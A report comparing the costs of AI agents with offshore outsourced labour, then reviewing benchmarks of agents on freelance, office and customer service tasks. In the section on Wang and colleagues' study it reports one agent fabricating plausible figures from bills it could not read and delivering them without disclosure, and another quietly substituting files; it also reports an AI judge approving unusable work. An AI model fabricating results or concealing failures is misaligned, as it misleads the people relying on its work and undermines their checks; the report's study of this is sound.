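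This is partly because companies upgrade to the newest model instead of keeping the old one at a lower price. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, costs half as much. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 and $50 for the company's most capable model. A customer moving from GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore pay half as much per token or two and a half times as much, depending on which model it chose.

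Agents also use more tokens per task as tasks get longer. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that every turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, so a ten-step task processes the same context ten times. Vendors use caching to charge less for text the model has already processed. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price.

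Bain's remaining explanation is that teams find more work for agents once they have them, which raises the total bill but not the cost per task. Bain says the cost per task often stays flat. If it did here, each task used twice as many tokens and companies ran 2.25 times as many tasks. They paid more because they got more done, so the 4.5-fold growth in token use is poor evidence that an agent costs more than an offshore worker.

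The choice of model can affect costs more than any of the factors above. AT&T was using 8 billion tokens a day when it reorganised its system so that large "super agents" pass tasks to smaller, specialised models. According to Bain, the company reported that its costs fell by 90% and its throughput tripled. This is one company's account, and Bain gives no error rates from before and after the change.

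Current prices make a cut of that size plausible. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, a hundredth of Astra's price. A company that moved 91% of its tokens from Astra to Luna would save 90% of its token costs, if Luna could do the work.

### What the agent costs besides tokens

For an AI customer service agent in a bank, McKinsey finds that tokens often make up only 20–25% of the costs that vary with use, while human oversight makes up 70–75%. In customer onboarding, it expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10–20% of the agent's runs. Exceptions are therefore expensive even if the agent is cheap, and McKinsey advises companies to redesign the process to reduce them.

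Agents also have fixed costs, including cloud infrastructure, monitoring and the data scientists who maintain them. Some agents need adjusting every couple of days. In one of McKinsey's examples, a conversational agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, or $4–6 per customer. Doubling the volume raises the total to only $15,000–20,000, or $3–4 per customer. A small company running its own agent can't spread fixed costs over many clients as a large BPO provider can.

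The whole onboarding process requires five to seven agents, several conventional systems and two to four teams of people. Even so, McKinsey estimates that the cost per customer can fall by 80%, from $50–150 to $10–30.

The 80% saving, from $50–150 to $10–30, is an illustration built from benchmarks, and it would probably be smaller if the work were already offshore. If the original cost is all labour at $36 an hour, the same hours at $12 would cost $17–50, and the saving would fall to about 40%.

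### Agent costs per hour of human work

In December 2025, Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of software tasks an agent can handle against the money spent on tokens. For each model, he divided the cost by the hours a human engineer would need. At the models' cheapest points, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for the engineer.

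The hourly cost rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. At these prices, the models had only a 50% chance of success, so if retries were independent, each success would cost about twice as much.

Ord suspected that the chart overstated the costs of OpenAI's models, and companies have since moved to newer ones, so the chart's pattern is more useful than its prices. The invoice agent's cost of $1.20 per hour of human work and Stakenborg's $17.60 both fall within Ord's range. The lower figure fits short, routine items that are well within a model's ability.

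Ord counts only the cost of tokens and compares it with the pay of an expensive engineer. At $13 an hour, the agent costs far less than the engineer at $120, but its tokens alone cost about as much as a call-centre worker in the Philippines.

### What offshore providers charge

The most useful measure of labour cost is the fully loaded hourly rate, which covers benefits, premises, technology and management as well as pay. Several companies that sell or broker outsourcing publish such rates for 2026, including the adviser PITON-Global, the broker OC and the staffing company Stealth Agents. Grigalashvili (2026), writing for the provider Helpware, quotes an index by rethinkCX in *Call Center Outsourcing Cost Comparison for 2027*.

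| Source | Offshore, per hour | United States, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| PITON-Global | $8–18 (Philippines) | $25–45 |
| OC, large providers | $12–20 (Asia Pacific) | $36–50 (with Canada) |
| OC, mid-size providers | $9–17 (Asia Pacific) | $29–37 (with Canada) |
| Grigalashvili | $8–15 (Philippines) | $28–42 |
| Stealth Agents | $6–14 (Philippines) | Not given |

All these companies want offshore labour to look cheap, but they have to quote rates that clients can actually get. Every offshore range includes $12, and every American range includes $36.

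### What vendors charge per resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 each time its agent, Fin, resolves a chat or email, and $1.99 plus phone charges for a call. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Customers can instead pay $2 per conversation or $0.10 for a standard action, such as looking up an order. Zendesk doesn't publish its rate, but the software company Coworker reports about $1.50 per resolution with a volume commitment and $2 without one. Competition may not push these prices down much further, since Salesforce (2026) announced in September that it had bought Intercom, by then renamed Fin.

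Aisling O'Reilly, who leads pricing for Fin, explains in Stripe's *Pricing AI products* that a client charged per conversation pays twice when the agent fails, once for the agent and again for the person who takes over. At $2 per conversation, an agent that resolves 70% of its conversations costs $2.86 per resolution.

Intercom can also charge for a resolution without knowing whether the answer helped. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A phone call counts as resolved if the caller gets at least one answer and is then cut off for any reason. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. It also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the client has set up to end with a handoff to a person, so the client pays for both Fin and the person.

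Outsource Accelerator's *The Outcome Trap* objects that a case may be counted as "resolved" when the customer has given up. The site covers the outsourcing trade and may favor it, but Intercom's own definitions support the objection.

The list price may not be the whole cost either. Salesforce notes beside most of its worked examples that they exclude charges for data and other services. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with software vendors, found in its reviews that a resolved conversation cost 1.4 to 2.1 times the list price once it counted data charges and escalations. At a list price of $2, that is $2.80 to $4.20. The consultancy may have an incentive to report high costs, since its clients are companies that fear they are overpaying. But if its figures are typical, some companies already pay more than the $3 that Gartner predicts for 2030.

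### One support case on equal terms

Suppose the pump maker receives 1,000 support cases by chat, and a person takes ten minutes on average to handle one. A team in Manila at $12 an hour costs $2 per case, or $2,000 in total, while an American team at $36 an hour costs $6,000.

The pump maker now has Fin handle enquiries before they reach the team. Suppose Fin resolves 70% of the cases, the rate Salesforce reports for its own agent over 4.3 million enquiries on its help site. The 300 cases left for people are harder than average and take 15 minutes each. Of the 700 customers whose cases are counted as resolved, 70 didn't get what they needed and phone instead. Each call takes another 15 minutes. Someone in Ohio also spends four hours reading a sample of chats and correcting the help articles Fin uses. The number of callbacks and the hours of upkeep are guesses, but neither cost is likely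 to be zero.

| Cost of 1,000 cases | Team in Manila | Team in the US |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 700 resolutions at $0.99 | $693 | $693 |
| 300 escalated cases | $900 | $2,700 |
| 70 callbacks | $210 | $630 |
| Upkeep in Ohio | $144 | $144 |
| Agent plus people | $1,947 | $4,167 |
| Saving from the agent | 3% | 31% |

The agent cuts human handling time by nearly half but saves almost no money compared with Manila labour. It breaks even at about $1.07 per resolution in Manila and $3.61 in the US. At $2 per resolution, it would make the Manila operation 33% more expensive and the American one 19% cheaper.

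A higher resolution rate doesn't necessarily save the client money. The 700 easier cases take a person just under eight minutes each, which costs $1.57 in Manila. If the client pays $2 for each of these cases the agent resolves, it loses 43 cents per case.

The Manila result is sensitive to the assumptions. Without the callbacks, the saving rises to 13%. The agent saves 17% if the provider charges $18 an hour instead of $12, but adds 18% to the cost if the provider charges $8.

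The cost of a contact depends as much on the human team's speed as on its hourly rate. PITON-Global advertises AI-assisted operations that handle 18–24 contacts an hour, three times its baseline. At $12 an hour, each contact would cost $0.50–0.67, less than Fin charges for a resolution. But PITON-Global puts the cost of a resolution at $2.85, which suggests that a resolution takes several contacts or that its figure for contacts per hour is too high. A buyer should still compare the agent with Manila workers who also use AI, because a provider can give those workers the same models.

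### How the baseline changes the answer

The savings look much larger if the calculation leaves out some of the agent's costs. ModelCompare's *Claude Fable 5* gives 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens as its example of one agent step. A case with eight such steps would cost $0.24 in tokens with GPT-6 Sol, $0.96 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.20 with GPT-6 Astra, before any caching discount. With GPT-6 Luna, it would cost about a cent.

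The $0.24 per case is about an eighth of the Manila team's $2, but it covers only the model, while the $2 includes managers, offices and software. If tokens made up 20–25% of variable costs, as in McKinsey's banking example, the variable cost would be $0.96–1.20 per case, close to what Fin charges. A pump maker probably needs less oversight than a bank, so its cost could be lower. According to CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that buyers should look at the price of a completed task instead of the price of tokens.

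Leaving out costs on the human side makes offshore workers look cheaper than they are. Stealth Agents puts the pay of an entry-level Filipino BPO worker at $2.50–4.00 an hour, or $0.42–0.67 for a ten-minute case. By that measure, Fin costs more than a person even when it resolves every case. But the pump maker would have to pay more than wages for a managed support team, since salary makes up only about half of the hourly rate, according to PITON-Global.

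Comparing agents with American workers can distort the result even more when the work is already offshore. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* compares AI support at $0.99–1.50 per resolution with $10–15 for a case handled by a person. At $12 an hour, a worker in Manila would have to spend 50 minutes on a case for it to cost $10. The $10–15 range may be fair for skilled American staff, but a company that already uses offshore support isn't paying it.

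*The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts wages alone for call-centre workers at about $243–1,948 a month in the Philippines and an average of $2,866 in the US.

A company that moves its support to Manila and installs an AI agent at the same time can easily attribute too much of the saving to the agent. In the example, the cost of 1,000 cases would fall by about two thirds, from $6,000 to $1,947. The move would account for $4,000 of the saving and the agent for the other $53.

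## Controlled tests on complete freelance projects and office tasks

Every cost comparison so far depends on how often the agent gets the work right, and many published success rates come from companies that sell agents. Researchers can measure success more directly by giving an agent an assignment that a professional has already completed and asking people to compare the two results.

### The Remote Labor Index

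*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects. The team, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. It discarded incomplete or unsuitable samples and added some projects from elsewhere, ending up with 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, web games and data dashboards.

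Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. That is about $22 an hour, which is between the Manila and US rates in the support example. The freelancers reported these hours and prices themselves.

The agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

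The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. More reassuringly, the team re-examined every AI success, and two of its members reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected.

The index also measures how much money agents could save, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation". This is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if the buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one:

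Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the price of the professional's work, and A is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed the project acceptably. If every agent failed, A is infinite and the buyer pays H. Here is an invented example with three projects:

| Project | Professional's price | Cost of agent's attempt | Acceptable? | Cheapest method that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | Yes | $5 |
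| Data dashboard | $200 | $15 | Yes | $15 |
| Architectural renders | $700 | $50 | No | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | $70 | | $720 |

The agent completes two of the three projects, so its automation rate is 67%, but its autoflation is only 28% because it fails on the most expensive one. The first round of tests showed a similar but smaller gap. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

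Autoflation also leaves out two costs that a real buyer would pay. One is the $50 spent on the failed renders, which would lower the saving in the example to 23%. The other is the labour of checking which results are acceptable. If someone at $36 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each project, the saving would fall to about 20%.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial product, which scored 2.5%. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, reports, web data collection and interactive charts. Many of the failures were crude. One video, for example, ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found that 36% of the AI's deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files.

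| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July score was originally slightly higher, at 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The original score matches 35 successes out of 218, and the current one matches 38 out of 240.

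The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. It also shows three examples of Fable 5's work, none of which a client would have accepted. One of them, a redesigned engagement ring, looked much better than earlier agents' attempts but still had crude prongs holding the stone.

Fable 5.2 raised the record to 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's published comparisons, cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, but the best agent still fails most of the projects.

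Better models are probably the main reason, but the testers also improved the conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 per project in the early tests, and agents spent only $2.34 on average. By July, an agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first round had understated what models could do, but they point out that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers installed more software and extended the time limit.

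### Critics, budgets and long projects

In the July tests, a second agent acted as a critic. It reviewed the first agent's finished work as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety introduced this "worker-critic loop" because agents tend to overrate their own work, and it reports that the loop improved results.

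The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Most projects didn't reach the limit, so average spending was lower. But these limits are high relative to the projects' median price of $200.

A client could try the agent first and hire a freelancer if it fails. If the client catches every failure, this saves money only when the attempt and the check together cost less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the freelancer's price. For a $200 project, they would have to cost less than about $32 at Fable 5's average success rate, or $83 at Fable 5.2's. A client who spent the full $150 on an attempt would need a freelancer's price of at least $949 to break even with Fable 5, or $363 with Fable 5.2, before paying anyone to check the work.

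Checking the work could also be expensive. Evaluators in the first round took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, which would cost about $7 at $36 an hour. But they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. They could also stop as soon as they found a serious flaw, which takes longer when the work is better.

The half-life model predicts that agents will fail more often on longer projects, but success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to large differences between kinds of work. For example, current agents can't transcribe music well, though a professional can transcribe a piece quickly. Yet agents need only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

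Length could still make a difference within one kind of work. If the longer projects include more coding and the shorter ones more music, the effects of length and subject could cancel out. GPT-5.5 also completed only 15 projects, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and Fable 5 completed 38, so there were few successes at any given length. Even so, for a company with a mixed list of projects, the quick ones may not be the easiest to give to an agent.

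### When an AI does the checking

Having experts judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see if it could replace them. The judge inspects the agent's and the professional's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold to match human decisions on four earlier models, then tested it on two newer models.

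| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge approved about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, although people had accepted only 15. A company that relied on the judge would therefore have accepted at least 28 unusable projects, nearly two thirds of those approved.

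This happened even though the judge may have caught up to 88% of GPT-5.5's failures, almost as large a share as the reviewer caught in the invoice example. That reviewer had few errors to miss because the agent was right 90% of the time. GPT-5.5 failed on nearly 94% of these projects, so missing one failure in eight was enough for bad work to outnumber good work among the approved projects. To tell whether a checker is good enough, a company needs to know how often the agent fails as well as what share of failures the checker catches.

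The judge also missed a larger share of failures as the agents improved. It approved only about 3% of the earlier models' work, so it can't have missed much more than 3% of their failures. It missed at least 11% of the two newer models' failures, which may have been more convincing. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. The judge would have had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to detect this.

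According to the Center, this is because judging such work requires the skill with professional software that the agents lack. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI checkers that share the blind spots of the AI they check. The worker-critic loop may worsen the problem, because an agent that revises its work until another AI approves it will tend to leave the flaws that AIs can't detect.

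The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, and it could save labour as a first filter. If people checked only the 45 Opus 4.8 projects it approved, they would have 195 fewer to review, but they would miss any good work it had wrongly rejected. They would still have to make the final decision. OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion about its automated grader for *GDPval*, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another.

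The result applies less to invoices, since ordinary code can check a total against a purchase order.

### What the index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming (the parts of software that users don't see). They also excluded work that requires contact with clients or a team, such as customer service, tutoring and project management. They left out testing software on a client's live system and open-ended jobs in which a freelancer works for the same client for months.

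These exclusions remove much of what companies send to BPO providers. The index includes some data entry and data extraction but no bookkeeping, and its largest categories include video, 3D modelling and graphic design. In most of its projects, a client commissions one original product and judges it as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues tried using detailed checklists but found that work could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional.

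In a bounded process, unlike a freelance commission, the provider handles thousands of similar items, and each has a right answer. An agent that can't design a convincing ring may still be good at reading invoices. But a 50% success rate, which would be impressive on commissions, would be useless for a company's invoices.

The 41.3% doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work that agents can do, either. The team left out content writing because AI could already complete many of those projects, so a fully representative sample might give a higher score. Such a sample would also include customer service and other work that the index doesn't test, which could raise or lower the score.

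### How agents do office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded both how people and agents worked and what they produced. The 16 tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and building a company web page. Three freelancers from Upwork did each task, as did four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. A program tested the work on each task at several checkpoints.

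Agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, while people mostly used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. This made agents fast at cleaning data but poor at judging how a document looked. Two thirds of the people who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did.

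Some of the agents' failures were hard to detect. In one task, the worker had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which is close to what the clerk in Manila does. One agent couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched for the reports online and used different files. That substitution may have been harmless because the reports were public, but a company's private invoices aren't available online.

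Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication if it rewards an agent for producing a result without checking how the agent produced it. The agent then succeeded at the task with the bills after they gave it a record of how a person had opened the bills one by one and combined the figures. Providers that already have written procedures for their clerks could try giving them to agents.

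The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 96% and 90% less. The agent costs are per attempt, whether or not the result was right, and exclude checking. If the $2.39 agent succeeded half the time and a freelancer redid the failures, a reviewer paid $36 an hour would wipe out the saving by spending about 17 minutes on each check. Shorter checks could miss fabricated data, because the reviewer may have to compare every number with the original to find it.

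The freelancers could use AI, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved it. Those who used it for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. The 17.7% figure seems to come from only about three sessions, so it is weak evidence that full automation slows people down.

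In one demonstration, the researchers split a data analysis task between a person and Manus, an agent that had failed the task alone because it couldn't navigate the folders. The person collected the files and Manus did the analysis correctly. Together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are far behind the models of late 2026, which probably read bills and navigate folders much better. A company using a newer model would still need to test how it handles a bill it can't read.

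### Agents, freelancers and a hybrid

The data company Toloka sells such a division of labour as a service called Tendem. An AI does the routine steps, and a human expert takes over when the AI is uncertain and checks the result. Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) compares the service with ChatGPT Agent and with freelancers from Upwork on 94 tasks. Many of the tasks are closer to outsourced office work than anything in the Remote Labor Index. They include collecting business contacts, filling in missing fields, converting file formats and organising raw data.

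| | Tendem | Freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Median cost | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average cost | $69.20 | $48 | Subscription |

Only client-ready results counted as good. Most of the rest needed edits or substantial rework, and ChatGPT Agent also declined 4.3% of the tasks.

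Toloka emphasises that Tendem's median cost per task was 36% lower than the freelancers'. For a company sending in all 94 tasks, the average matters more, because it reflects the few difficult tasks that needed a lot of expert time. The whole set cost about $6,500 with Tendem and $4,500 with freelancers. The hybrid was faster and produced 70 good results to the freelancers' 50, but the cost per good result was nearly the same, at $93 for Tendem and $90 for freelancers.

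Toloka designed and ran this comparison of its own product. It commissioned the tasks and generally hired the cheapest freelancer with a job success score above 80%, so better-paid freelancers might have done as well as Tendem. The raters didn't know which system had produced each result, but only one person rated each task. Tendem's cost covers labour and computing but excludes any profit for Toloka, while the freelancers' cost is the price a client would pay.

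The freelancers' score is a useful baseline, even if the comparison favours Tendem. The Remote Labor Index kept only professional work that a client would accept, so its professionals succeed on every project by design. A company that hires from a marketplace doesn't get such consistent results. ChatGPT Agent's 40.4% looks better against the freelancers' 53.2% than against a perfect score, especially since the agent typically finished in about six minutes. The freelancers may have used AI too, because Toloka didn't tell them whether they could.

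### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Other benchmarks cover more ordinary office work than the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks such as preparing a price quote or answering a question about a pension plan, drawn from 44 occupations. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham reviewed all three benchmarks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

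| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People | People | AI with a list of facts to check |
| Top score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

On *GDPval*, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's on 60% of tasks and rated the two equal on another 14%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on APEX-Agents. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of both and would probably score higher.

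Brand and Burnham say that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could do the whole job. All three benchmarks give the agent fixed instructions and grade what it produces, and no client can change the request or comment on a draft. *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the files the agent needs. APEX-Agents is somewhat more realistic because it mixes the useful documents with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. But none of the three requires an agent to know a company's policies or follow its strategy.

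If a benchmark supplied the documents behind the invoice for the overpriced seals, an agent could write an excellent note explaining the discrepancy. But if a buyer agreed to the higher price by phone and nobody wrote it down, the agent could not learn that from the documents.

Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. In outsourced work, their objection applies strongly to exceptions but less to ordinary items. An ordinary invoice, much like a benchmark task, arrives with nearly everything the clerk needs. The agent would still have to process thousands of invoices consistently, which one graded attempt at each task can't test.

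Benchmarks also cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks with a US government list of occupations and found that the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations had substantial coverage. The map includes only public benchmarks on which agents still have room to improve, so it leaves out some tasks that older tests cover.

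According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The agents had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, and graders held them to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

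That 65% is the share of the grading criteria the models met, not the share of tasks they completed acceptably. An article that meets two thirds of its requirements still needs revision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models in November, including these two newer ones, and that none met its standard for employees. Research and graphic design need more judgement than most outsourced processes, so a model that fails Epoch's tests might still do well at accounts work.

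## Controlled tests on repeated customer service and data processing tasks

The Manila clerk in the earlier example handles 6,000 invoices a year. An agent that got 98% of them right would still get 120 wrong, and the pump maker couldn't tell from the average which 120. If the agent always misread invoices from the same three suppliers, a person could process those and the agent could handle the rest. If any invoice might be wrong, somebody would have to check them all, or the company would have to accept the errors.

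### Measuring consistency with pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over a set of tasks. Programmers had been using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits code because they can run tests and discard the attempts that fail. It suits customer service less well, because a customer who receives the wrong refund isn't helped if the agent would have got it right on the next try.

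To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then divide the number of ways to choose k of the successes by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten scores 36/45, or 80%, when k is 2.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But success rates vary from task to task, so agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they succeed on all eight attempts.

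| How the agent reaches a 90% average | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half of the tasks always succeed, and half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and one never does | 90% |

If repeat attempts at a task are independent, raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives the lowest possible pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts. Real scores tend to be well above this minimum. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61.2% of online shopping tasks on average. The calculation predicts that it would succeed on all eight attempts for about 2% of tasks, but the actual figure was just under 25%.

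Newer models show the same pattern on CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks in-car assistants. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 68% of single attempts and in all three attempts (pass^3) on 53% of tasks, compared with the 31% expected if attempts were independent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and 58%, so it was more consistent despite a slightly lower single-attempt success rate.

All three agents in the table would get about 100 of 1,000 different invoices wrong, so a low pass^k doesn't mean more errors across a company's invoices. The cost formula would give the same result for all three, but the company could deal with their errors in different ways. Running the first agent twice and comparing the answers would expose many of its mistakes. The third agent would repeat its mistakes, but a trial run would show which kinds of invoice not to give it.

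### Simulated customers with a policy and a database

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. When the conversation ends, software compares the final database with the only result that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the agent's replies included any information the customer needed.

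The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, so if a customer asks for one, the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and rebook. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o exchanged the first of two items immediately, so the customer could no longer exchange the second.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Without the written policy, its score fell by 4.4 points on the retail tasks and 22.4 points on the airline tasks. The small retail drop suggests that it relied mostly on common sense for those tasks, which would be little help to a company with unusual rules.

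Agents have since become much better at the shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led in August with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), which collects published scores. Sierra has also added harder tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the second version, τ²-bench, includes 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as a caller to a support line might change a setting on their phone.

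The third version, which Sierra describes in *τ³-Bench*, adds a bank and telephone calls. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and some of the agent's tools appear only in those documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) report in *τ-Knowledge* that a task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it.

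GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.5% of the tasks, and no model completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts (pass^4). When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the top score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. The best score had doubled in nine months, but the leading agent still failed nearly half of the tasks.

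Telephone calls are harder still. GPT-5 completed 85% of the 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks in *τ-Voice* when it worked in writing, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear sound. According to Sierra, this fell to 26–38% with accents, background noise, interruptions and poor connections. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the caller's identity.

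Voice agents have to answer quickly, so Sierra also compares them with text models that don't reason before replying, which complete about 54% of tasks. Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with these models in about eight months. Voice scores are still more useful to a call centre deciding what to automate, because the much higher text scores are a poor guide to performance on phone calls.

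### Requests that arrive in pieces

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test that Salesforce's research lab built around its own customer relationship management software. The researchers filled two Salesforce systems with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. For each company, they wrote 100 queries of each of 19 types, covering customer service, sales and price quotes. In the single-turn version, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a simulated customer reveals the details gradually, and the agent has to ask for what is missing.

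The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse when it had to ask.

| Company sells to | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

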